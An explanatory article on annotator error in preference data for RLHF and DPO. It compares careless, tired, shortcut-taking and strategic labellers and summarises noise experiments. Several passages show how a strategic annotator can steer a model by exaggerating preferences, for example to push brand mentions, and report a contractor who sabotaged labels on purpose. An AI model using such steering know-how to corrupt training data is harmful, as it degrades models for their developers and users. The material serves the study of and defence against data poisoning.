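# Careless, satisficing and fatigued annotators compared with strategic ones in preference data

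## How preference labels are made and who makes them

Developers train AI chat models in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and later stages train it to answer questions. For one of these stages, annotators (people who label data for AI training) read two responses to the same request and record which is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Preference labels influence the length and tone of a model's answers and which requests it declines.

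An annotator may label the worse response as better on purpose, to push the model in some direction, or by guessing, because reading two long answers closely is slow. A developer who mistakes one cause for the other will probably choose the wrong remedy, and the two are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. This difficulty begins with how a comparison becomes training data.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

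Suppose a tenant pastes a rental agreement into a chat window and asks whether it allows them to leave early. That request is the prompt. The model in training usually generates both responses to it, as two random draws, though *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes drawing them from two different models. Say the first response answers in three sentences and cites the clause, and the second fills a page with headings, a list of exceptions and a draft letter to the landlord. An annotator reads the agreement and both responses, then clicks on one.

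The basic record of a comparison holds only the prompt, the two responses and a single digit, which is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. The developer pools these records from many annotators and prompts, and can train on them in one of two ways.

One way developers use preference labels is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that annotators preferred tend to score above the ones they rejected. The language model then writes new responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is useful because the reward model can score any number of responses that no annotator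 has seen, but for the same reason, a bad pattern in the labels can spread well beyond the comparisons that contained it.

The other route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the language model.

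### The Bradley–Terry formula

Both routes usually rest on the same assumption about how scores relate to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one of them:

P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 1/2. If r₁ is 1 higher than r₂, e^(−1) is about 0.368 and 1/1.368 is 0.731, so response 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

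Training reverses this calculation. The developer has the labels and looks for the scores that would make them most probable. If 73 of 100 annotators chose the page-long answer to the tenant, the best-fitting gap would be about 1 in its favour; if they split evenly, it would be 0. Real datasets rarely have 100 labels for one pair, so a reward model estimates the gap from labels on similar pairs. In DPO, the score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the language model to its probability under the frozen copy. The rest of the formula stays the same.

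The formula allows for disagreement. When two responses' scores differ by 1, it predicts that 27 labels in 100 will favor the lower-scoring one. Those 27 labels are useful because they distinguish a mild preference from an overwhelming one. But the formula has no term for the reason behind a label, so a guess counts as much as a considered dissent.

Surprising labels also have a larger effect. In each training step, a label's effect on the gap is proportional to the probability that the formula gave to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1, a label that agrees with the scores has a weight of 0.27, while one that contradicts them has a weight of 0.73, nearly three times as much.

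### Who the annotators are in 2026

Leading developers hire much of this labour through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that recruit professionals to train models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

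Single projects can be very large. The journalist Joseph Cox obtained internal documents about this work at OpenAI, and his *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic. A week later, his *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reported, citing a document, that some OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

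*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025) estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024. Of the annotators it surveyed, 84% held at least a bachelor's degree and 94% had other professional or academic commitments. Scale AI, which sells annotated data, hosts the study on its site, so the flattering findings deserve some caution. The estimate also covers every kind of annotation, including transcribing speech and marking objects in video, so the number of people who compare chat responses must be smaller.

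Comparing responses can be demanding work. *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers, hired through the data firm Snorkel AI, gave feedback on Anthropic's coding tool. According to Business Insider, which reviewed the project's guidelines, the engineers compared code from two models and chose the one they preferred, without knowing which versions of the models they were judging. One contractor said the aim was essentially to train the tool to write simpler code that is easier to maintain. Generalists get broader instructions. A writer for The Spinoff was paid $350 for seven or eight hours of onboarding, which included long documents on how to rate responses for accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety.

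Pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs, which earns referral fees, gave a typical advertised range of $35 to $150 an hour and a median of $50 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Pay depends as much on the platform as on the skill. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

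Annotators can earn much less than the advertised rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, including people who rate search results. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns under $12 per hour at the desk. Most respondents (87%) said they regularly received tasks they were inadequately trained for, and over half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The sample is small and a union has its own interest in such findings, but the gap between $15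 and the advertised $50 is large enough that a buyer paying a data firm for expert judgement has reason to ask what the annotator receives.

Researchers who need fewer labels often turn to crowd platforms, websites where anyone who qualifies can do short paid tasks. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators from Prolific, one such platform, were paid about $18 an hour to compare responses side by side. The annotators for *PlaylistEval* (2026), who chose between two answers to questions about video, averaged $8.23. Both projects used the labels to evaluate models rather than train them, but the annotator's task is much the same for both purposes.

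Users of chat products also supply labels, without pay. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to one message and asks which is better. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data from users who have opted in among Anthropic's training sources. Cai and Li point out that users are the best judges of their own questions; for example, the tenant knows whether a draft letter would help. But users also have no reason to answer carefully. And because they write the prompts, a developer cannot insert a gold question, an ordinary-looking item whose right answer the developer already knows.

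Contractors work under closer supervision. Cox found that on the OpenAI projects, some contractors review the work of others, and that Mercor removes people it catches using AI to do a task. A reviewer can spot a skipped instruction or a suspiciously quick submission, but it is often harder to tell whether the annotator picked the right response.

### The missing answer key

A computer can check whether code works by running it. But as Josh Dzieza observed in an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, which the Chinese portal 凤凰网 republished as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), there is no objective test of whether work such as a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

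Criteria help, but they do not remove disagreement. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for testing reward models, a small group of PhD students judged each pair of outputs against an explicit written criterion. The project still discarded 15% of its samples because the students could not agree on which output was better. The students were presumably careful and had clear instructions, which suggests that a fair amount of the disagreement in ordinary preference data comes from honest differences in judgment.

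Careless labels are hard to tell apart from honest disagreement. In the tenant example, suppose that 70% of careful readers prefer the page-long answer and 30% prefer the three-sentence one, and that one annotator in five clicks without reading. Of 100 labels, the 80 careful annotators give 56 to the long answer and 24 to the short one, and the 20 careless annotators give 10 to each. The short answer gets 34 votes, of which 24 are considered opinions. A developer who deletes every minority vote as an error loses those 24 and removes only 10 careless labels. The other 10 stay in the data because they happen to match the majority.

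Counting up one annotator's choices over many items does not solve the problem either. Cai and Li show why with a short formula. Let p be the share of people who would prefer response 1 on careful reading, and let η (eta) be the annotator's effort level, the share of items that the annotator labels with full attention, from 0 to 1. On attentive items the annotator chooses response 1 with probability p, and on the rest with probability 1/2. Together that gives:

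P(label = 1) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Suppose response 1 always comes from model A and response 2 from model B, and an annotator picks model A's response 60 times in 100. The annotator could be fully attentive (η = 1), with careful readers preferring model A's response 60% of the time. The annotator could also have read only 20 of the 100 items (η = 0.2) and flipped a coin on the rest, with model A's response better every time. Model A would then get all 20 attentive labels and 40 of the 80 coin flips, which also makes 60. No analysis of those 100 labels can separate the two cases, so the developer needs other information. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate p.

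Random choice is only one way a label can fail. A strategic annotator misreports preferences to change what the trained model does. An inattentive annotator gives careless labels, which don't depend on the content of the responses. Hasty or tired annotators do read the responses, but too fast or for too long to judge well. Satisficing annotators stop at the first answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. Anchoring occurs when a suggestion the annotator has already seen, such as a model's own verdict on the pair, shifts their judgement towards it. Some annotators give the comparison to an AI system and submit its choice as their own.

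## Two explanations for a bad label: steering the model or saving effort

Researchers who study bad labels mathematically mostly assume either that annotators label to influence what the trained model will do, or that they read less carefully than the developer asked in order to save time. A developer who fears steering will look for a training method that gives annotators nothing to gain by lying, while one who suspects haste will check the work and reward care.

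### Annotators who want a different model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models annotators with conflicting preferences. Each annotator has a reward function, which scores every possible response by how much that annotator would like the trained model to produce it. The score is a weighted sum of the response's features, such as brevity or accuracy, and the weights differ between annotators. An annotator's payoff is the average score of the trained model's responses under their own reward function. It does not include wages or working time. The developer wants the model with the highest average payoff across annotators.

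An honest annotator chooses between two responses with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their own rewards. A strategic annotator picks a different set of reward weights and labels every item as someone with those weights would, so their labels look like those of a sincere person with unusual tastes. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever labels the others submit, honest labelling gives each annotator an expected utility at least as high as any alternative.

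Existing methods fail this test, as an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows. Suppose two annotators judge answers to the tenant's question about leaving early. One cares only about brevity and the other only about thoroughness. The developer can train the model towards style A, which scores 0.5 on both features, or style B, which scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on thoroughness. If both annotators label honestly, A wins with a total of 1 against B's 0.75, and the annotator who likes brevity gets a payoff of 0.5. Suppose instead that this annotator pretends to dislike thoroughness as much as they like brevity. Style A then appears to be worth 0 to them, so its total falls to 0.5. B wins, and the annotator's payoff rises to 0.75.

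A liar can do far more damage by claiming to care about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose nine of ten annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the tenth cares only about mentions of a certain brand. Nobody cares about semicolons. Style A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Style B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on brand mentions and 0.995 on semicolons. Honest labels give A a total of 8.91 and B a total of 0.1. But if the tenth annotator pretends to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 9, B appears to be worth 8.96 and wins. The nine then get nothing and the tenth gets 0.1.

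The trick works because the honest annotators all have a weight of zero on semicolons, so nothing in their labels offsets the exaggeration. It is also easy, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats a strong preference as a consistent one. An annotator can fake a weight of 9 by choosing the response with more semicolons almost every time.

However, the trick relies on estimating a separate reward function for each annotator and then adding them up. Pooling all the labels into one reward model limits what a single liar can do. If the other nine annotators ignore semicolons, a response with more semicolons wins at most 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 55% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.2, which is too small to outweigh accuracy.

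Annotators still have some reason to lie when their labels are pooled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), drawing on work by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, points out that standard training implicitly works like a Borda count, which gives an option a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. A voter can therefore help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

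### The price of making lies pointless

A developer could choose a training method under which annotators never gain by lying. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can leave annotators with as little as 1/k of the average payoff they could have had, where k is the number of annotators.

The proof treats preference training as an election. Each annotator ranks several possible responses to a single prompt. An annotator's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice just under 1, and everything else almost nothing. Any training method that selects one response is then a voting rule. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, a strategyproof voting rule that can elect at least three different options must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects the favourite of one fixed voter. A strategyproof training method therefore either always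 selects one annotator's favourite or can produce at most two of the responses.

A method that always picks one annotator's favourite can choose badly, and so can a method that can only produce two responses. In the first case, suppose there are ten annotators and the other nine rank that favourite last. All nine most prefer the response that the first annotator ranks second. The method then picks a response worth a total of about 1, when another was worth nearly 10. In the second case, all ten annotators may consider both responses nearly worthless.

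Choosing the dictator by lottery is also strategyproof, because a lie only matters if the liar's name is drawn, and then the liar loses their favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this random dictatorship as its central example of a strategyproof method. But if every annotator has a different favourite and all of them share a second choice, the lottery picks a response that only one annotator wants, even though the second choice would have given everyone a utility of nearly 1. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options.

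The result describes the worst case, which requires annotators whose preferences conflict sharply. If nine in ten annotators want accurate answers, following one chosen at random produces an accurate model nine times in ten. The theorem also requires that annotators never gain by lying, even slightly. Kleine Buening and colleagues relax this requirement and, with some assumptions about the features, come close to the best outcome by taking the median of the annotators' estimated weights.

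### Annotators who want to finish sooner

The effort model is much simpler, and it underlies the previous section's formula, 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns each item a hidden variable V. With probability η, the annotator gives the item full attention and V is 1. Otherwise, the annotator chooses a label at random and V is 0. The developer sees the label but not V. Half the random labels match the careful judgement by chance, so the flip rate, the share of labels that differ from that judgement, is (1 − η)/2. An annotator who attends to 80% of items has a flip rate of 10%.

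This version treats every item alike. An annotator with η = 0.8 is as likely to read a 2,000-word answer as a one-line answer, and as likely to guess on an obvious pair as on a close one. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also describe a version in which low effort blurs every judgement a little. It adds one number, θ (theta), to the Bradley–Terry formula:

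P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r₁ − r₂)))

At θ = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and at θ = 0 every label is a coin flip. In between, the annotator behaves as if the two responses were closer in quality than they are. In physics terms, θ is an inverse temperature, so the choices become more random as it falls.

The two versions have almost the same accuracy on close pairs. When the scores differ by 1, a careful annotator picks the better response 73% of the time, while an annotator who flips a coin on half the items and one with θ = 0.5 each do so 62% of the time. Their accuracy differs much more on easy pairs. At a gap of 6, the careful annotator is right 99.8% of the time, the one with θ = 0.5 95% of the time, and the one who flips coins only 75% of the time. Skimming is usually enough to get very easy items right, so a developer can infer that an annotator who often misses them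 is probably not reading at all.

### Two meanings of "strategic"

Liu and colleagues write that annotators may choose η "strategically", by which they mean to save effort rather than to influence the model. Suppose a platform pays $1 per comparison, and that careful reading takes six minutes and clicking without reading takes one. An annotator who reads everything earns $10 an hour. One who reads half the items and clicks through the rest averages three and a half minutes per item and earns about $17 an hour. This annotator gains nothing if the model changes and might prefer that it not get worse.

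Economists call this situation moral hazard. The annotator decides how careful to be, but carelessness mostly harms the developer, who cannot observe that decision. In the economic model, the annotator weighs the pay against the effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* shows that when a bonus depends on passing a test, the effort level that is best for the annotator falls towards the pass mark as the developer checks more items. This is because luck matters less, so the annotator needs a smaller safety margin.

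Some papers treat influence and income as one motive. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls a method truthful if honest feedback earns each worker more "long-term influence or payment" than misreporting does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated annotators. The distinction affects the remedy. A bonus for accurate work gives an annotator who wants money a reason to read, but one who wants to change the model may be willing to lose the bonus.

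A tired annotator is not strategic in either sense, because attention fails after six hours of reading whether or not the annotator wants it to. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion and lack of expertise among the causes of poor labels, and their formula can give an exhausted annotator the same η as one who is saving effort. But a bonus works only on annotators who could have read more carefully, while exhausted annotators need a break and those who lack the expertise need a different task.

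### The patterns each explanation predicts

If the models are right, the causes should produce different patterns in the data. The tiredness column extends the coin-flip model to an annotator whose η falls over a working session.

| | Steering the model | Choosing low effort | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Towards the outcome the annotator wants | None | None, but errors become more common as the session goes on |
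| Same item shown twice | Usually the same answer | Often a different answer | Usually the same answer early on, less often later |
| Errors of different annotators | Related if they share an aim | Unrelated | Unrelated in direction |
| Effect of higher pay | Little, unless lying puts the pay at risk | More care, if pay depends on quality | Little, and longer hours could make it worse |

Liu and colleagues give a formula for how often annotators agree with themselves on repeated items. If a fully attentive annotator contradicts their own earlier answer with probability δ/2, an annotator with attentiveness η gives the same answer twice with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. With δ = 0.1, the two answers match 95% of the time for a fully attentive annotator, about 73% for one with η = 0.5, and 50% for one who only flips coins. A strategic annotator who exaggerates a preference would be at least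 as consistent as an honest one, so repeated items don't help identify strategic annotators.

Under the effort model, a flat raise alone doesn't give an annotator a reason to work more carefully, because they receive it whether or not they read the responses. It can still help if it makes the job worth keeping and the developer dismisses people for poor work.

An annotator who guesses at random will get about 50% of gold questions right, so one who scores far below that over many questions cannot simply be guessing. They may be choosing the worse response on purpose, although a developer should first check whether they misread the instructions or mixed up the buttons.

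### Real shortcuts are not coin flips

Annotators who want to save effort tend to use a shared shortcut, such as judging by length or formatting instead of quality, so their errors can lean one way. According to the table, such errors suggest steering, especially if several annotators make the same ones, but that test would be useful only if careless annotators chose at random.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people from Prolific read 1,000 pairs of responses. The website blurred all the text, and annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. In only 1.9% of trials did an annotator uncover less than a tenth of the words, and some of those may have been accidental clicks. Choosing without reading was therefore rare. But annotators disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. If the page-long answer to the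 tenant cites the wrong clause in its last paragraph, many annotators will miss the error, and their labels will all favour the long answer more than careful labels would. No one needs to have intended it.

These annotators were probably more careful than most. Each labelled only ten pairs, had an approval rating of at least 95% on Prolific, and used an interface that made it obvious which words they had uncovered. Blind clicking is probably more common in ordinary projects, and there is no reason to expect skipping to be less common.

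The design of a task can also push errors in one direction. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) points out that some answers create extra work, such as a written justification or a follow-up question, and that survey researchers have long known that people avoid such answers. Suppose an interface asks for a written explanation whenever an annotator marks a response as "much better". Annotators in a hurry will mark it "slightly better" instead, and the developer will conclude that most differences in quality are small. These errors are consistent, but the annotators aren't trying to steer the model.

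Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a similar problem in two datasets of human feedback. When they removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators who answered at random would also cause some change, because random ratings pull averages towards the middle and small majorities change easily. But the inconsistency also leaned in particular directions, which random answers would not produce. The datasets contain ratings as well as comparisons, so the figures may not apply to preference labels, but they are evidence against treating inconsistent annotators as harmless noise.

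Ghafouri and colleagues raise a deeper problem for the effort model, which is that some annotators may have no preference to report. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. An annotator who reads two replies to a greeting with full attention may still have no reason to choose either one. Their answers on repeated items will look just like those of someone who isn't reading, so a developer who uses the formula will underestimate their η. The opposite mistake is also possible, since an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative" can be perfectly consistent and still give the wrong labels.

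### Evidence that each type exists

Some workers have described annotators saving effort. One contractor on an OpenAI project told Cox that they saw people using AI "all the time", and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another, who lost their job for using AI, said they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained of people who cheat and then protest when the platform removes them. These few anecdotes don't show how common the behaviour is, but they come from people who did the work, and the motives they describe are ordinary.

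The overall noise rate in a preference dataset cannot show how much of the noise is careless and how much, if any, is deliberate. Liu and colleagues cite several studies for the claim that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets. If all of it came from annotators choosing at random on items they hadn't read, a 20% rate of flipped labels would mean that they read only 60% of the items. But some of the noise must be honest disagreement.

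There is much less evidence of steering. A contractor who had trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This anonymous account may be the only publicly documented case of deliberate steering in paid preference annotation.

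The account fits neither model neatly. The same person guessed on some items and reversed the labels on others, so no single value of η describes their work. If they had sabotaged half their items and guessed on the rest, about three quarters of their labels would have contradicted the careful judgement, a rate that carelessness alone cannot produce. Sabotage also takes some effort, since the annotator has to read both responses to know which is worse.

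A strategyproof training method would not have stopped this contractor. Such a method removes the incentive for annotators to misreport their preferences, but someone who wants a worse model and labels accordingly is reporting their preferences truthfully, in the terms of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

Steering is probably uncommon in large paid projects. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but contractors seldom know how a developer will combine their labels or what the other annotators chose. In the project on Anthropic's coding tool, they did not know which versions of the models they were comparing. An annotator who supplies one label in 10,000 also has little chance of changing the model, but can be sure of saving an hour by clicking faster.

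The lack of known cases of sabotage is only weak evidence that it is rare. Annotators who admit to it risk losing their income, and a patient saboteur can label honestly on most topics, pass the gold questions and lie only where they care about the outcome. Developers should worry most about small groups with a stake in the result, such as ten people who rate answers about a disputed election. Each provides a tenth of the labels and probably has a strong opinion about what the model should say.

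## Estimating the damage each kind of bad label does to a trained model

Suppose careful annotators prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, but one annotator in five isn't careful. If the others choose at random, A gets 48 votes in 100 from the careful annotators and 10 from the others, for a total of 58. If the others always vote for B because they want the model to answer that way, A gets only the 48 votes from the careful annotators. The result is the same if they pick the longer response and B is longer.

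The Bradley–Terry formula converts each share into a score gap, which is the natural logarithm of A's votes divided by B's.

| What the other fifth do | A's share of labels | Score gap in A's favour | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label carefully | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| Flip coins | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| Always vote for B | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| Pick the longer response (B) | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

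The last column describes a model that can write only A or B, starts out equally likely to write either, and trains until it fits the labels exactly. DPO multiplies the log ratio of new to old probability by a constant, β (beta), which limits how far training moves the model. A common setting is 0.1. At that setting, a gap of 0.41 means a log ratio of 4.1, or odds of about 58 to 1. RLHF usually penalizes moving away from the starting model, with β as the strength of the penalty, and leads to the same result.

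The same number of bad labels can leave the model almost unchanged or reverse its behaviour. Training also magnifies small majorities in the labels, so the direction of the errors matters more than their number.

### From one pair to a whole dataset

A reward model is trained on the text of many response pairs, so it can learn any pattern the labeling errors share.

Coin-flip labels don't systematically favor any kind of response. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, each response's share of the labels moves a fifth of the way towards 50%, which reduces a score gap of 1 to 0.78 and a gap of 3 to 1.83. No gap can exceed 2.2, because a response that every careful annotator prefers still gets only 90% of the labels. The ranking of responses stays the same, because a response that most careful annotators prefer still gets most of the labels. The developer can undo part of the shrinkage by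 lowering β, since halving both β and every score gives the same trained model.

Strategic annotators change what the reward model learns to favor. Suppose a fifth of annotators vote for any response that recommends a certain brand, and otherwise vote like everyone else. When careful annotators would split evenly, the response with the brand gets 60% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher. Collecting more labels from the same people makes that estimate more precise but no closer to what careful annotators want.

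When annotators share a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, the reward model learns to reward the cue they rely on. Suppose that in many pairs like A and B, the better response is the longer one half the time. It gets 68% of the labels when it is longer and 48% when it is shorter. The average is 58%, the same as when careless annotators flip coins, so a developer who only counts how often the better response wins can't distinguish the two cases. But the reward model's input includes the length of each response, so it can fit both shares. It does so by giving 0.34 points for the difference in quality that annotators were supposed to judge and a larger 0.42 points for being longer.

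The same arithmetic applies to steering and shortcuts, but a brand comes up in few conversations, while in almost every pair one response is longer than the other. A shortcut such as choosing the longer response can therefore change nearly everything the model writes, even though no one intended it to.

### What random labels cost

Experiments on noisy labels usually report the flip rate, (1 − η)/2, rather than the effort level η. A flip rate of 30% means that annotators read 40% of the items, a rate of 40% means they read 20%, and a rate of 50% means they read none.

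The developer can compensate for random flips by collecting more labels, but the number needed rises steeply with the flip rate. Flips multiply a majority's expected lead by η, which is 1 minus twice the flip rate, while sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. The developer therefore needs about 1/η² times as many labels to see a preference equally clearly. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

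Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found a curve of roughly this shape using T5 models, which are now old. A model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt, either summaries of Reddit posts or replies in a conversation. Gao and colleagues used a T5 reward model with 11 billion parameters to label each pair of responses, and treated its labels as correct. They then corrupted the labels, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and measured how often its responses outscored those it had written before training.

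They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise reverses each correct label with a fixed probability.
- Stochastic noise draws the label from the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap scaled down, so most errors fall on close pairs. This is the version of low effort in which θ is below 1.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before comparing them.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time, but training made the model worse when 50% were wrong. The three types of noise did about the same damage at any noise rate.

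Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in two public datasets and used the data to train small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 models, whose responses GPT-5 judged. Under DPO, the first 20% of reversals lowered the win rate by 5 to 8.5 points and the next 20% lowered it by another 8.5 to 11. Llama's win rate on dialogue, for example, fell from 85.4% to 80.4% and then to 69.8%. When they used reward models to pick the best of 20 responses, the win rate fell by 2 to 8 points and then by another 7 to 13.

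These experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, reversing 40% of all the labels at random would make 45% wrong. A quarter is plausible, since earlier work cited by Gao and colleagues put the noise in crowd workers' preferences at 19% to 37%. Wang and colleagues therefore probably measured losses on the steep part of the curve.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports noise as the share of training labels replaced with arbitrary ones, which is closer to a measure of annotator effort. Replacing half the labels lowered its reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores about 50%, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. A project whose annotators read only half the items and labeled the rest arbitrarily would therefore lose a noticeable but not disastrous amount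 of accuracy.

### Damage that accuracy doesn't reveal

Accuracy can understate the harm that random label noise does to a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference dataset with up to half the labels reversed. With 10% reversed, the models picked the preferred response in held-out pairs only 0.9 percentage points less often. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved with 16% of labels reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% reversed for one with 2 billion.

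Similarly, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that random flips should halve a score gap of 3 between two responses at a flip rate of 15%, and a very small gap at 25%, without changing which response is ahead. Accuracy measures only which response is ahead, so a developer who monitors only accuracy will miss most of the damage. In the extreme case, with half the labels reversed, Wu found that using the reward model to choose among 64 responses was no better than choosing at random. The chosen responses' scores still rose with the number of candidates, as they would if the selection had been working.

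Random noise also made the reward models rely more on length. In the smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed, even though the reversals were unrelated to length. Length is probably easier to learn than accuracy or tact, so models still learn it when the labels carry less information. Random errors can therefore cause a mild version of the damage done when annotators share a shortcut.

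Wu also tested which errors do the most harm. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Carelessness alone could not cause the near-total loss, because annotators choosing at random would reverse only half of the close pairs. A bias shared by many annotators might come closer to causing it, since even a slight bias can reverse a close pair.

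### Errors that point the same way

Gao and colleagues' finding that the type of noise hardly matters applies only to the three types they tested, none of which was a bias shared by annotators. In all three, errors were as likely to favor long responses as short ones, so the errors had no consistent pattern for the model to learn.

Gao and colleagues considered a more systematic kind of error. Earlier robotics work had simulated a "myopic" annotator, who judges only the last part of what they see. Gao and colleagues left this error out because people don't usually judge texts by their endings. That is reasonable, but de Langis and colleagues have since found that annotators often skip the later parts of responses, which is the reverse error.

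In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) planted a shared bias of known size to see its effect. They signed every response in a public dataset with a first name that earlier studies had associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then compared the responses. Each judged quality and added a personal bonus for one kind of name, worth about 1 point on average. A 1-point bonus is enough for a response to win 73% of comparisons with otherwise equal ones.

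After DPO, the probability that a model with 500 million parameters signed with a woman's name rose from 0.498 to 0.964. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 0.465 to 0.967.

The result for the race-coded names is more surprising, because a third of the annotators leaned the opposite way. Among pairs that differed only in the name, the favoured kind won by a score gap of 0.70, or about two thirds of the votes. DPO still raised the probability of the favoured kind from 0.517 to 0.991 in the smaller model. This can happen because, as in the opening example, DPO divides the gap by β. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.70 becomes a log ratio of 7, or odds of about 1,100 to 1, if training runs to completion. Dissenting annotators reduce the gap, but training can turn any remaining majority into near-certainty.

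Real annotators' biases may have weaker effects than simulated ones, because simulated annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and a name at the end of a response is easy to learn. Ferrara and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 real annotators. Those annotators tended to choose longer responses. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by a third, or 96 tokens (words or parts of words), and the larger model's by 68 tokens. Some of the extra length may be justified, because longer answers are sometimes better.

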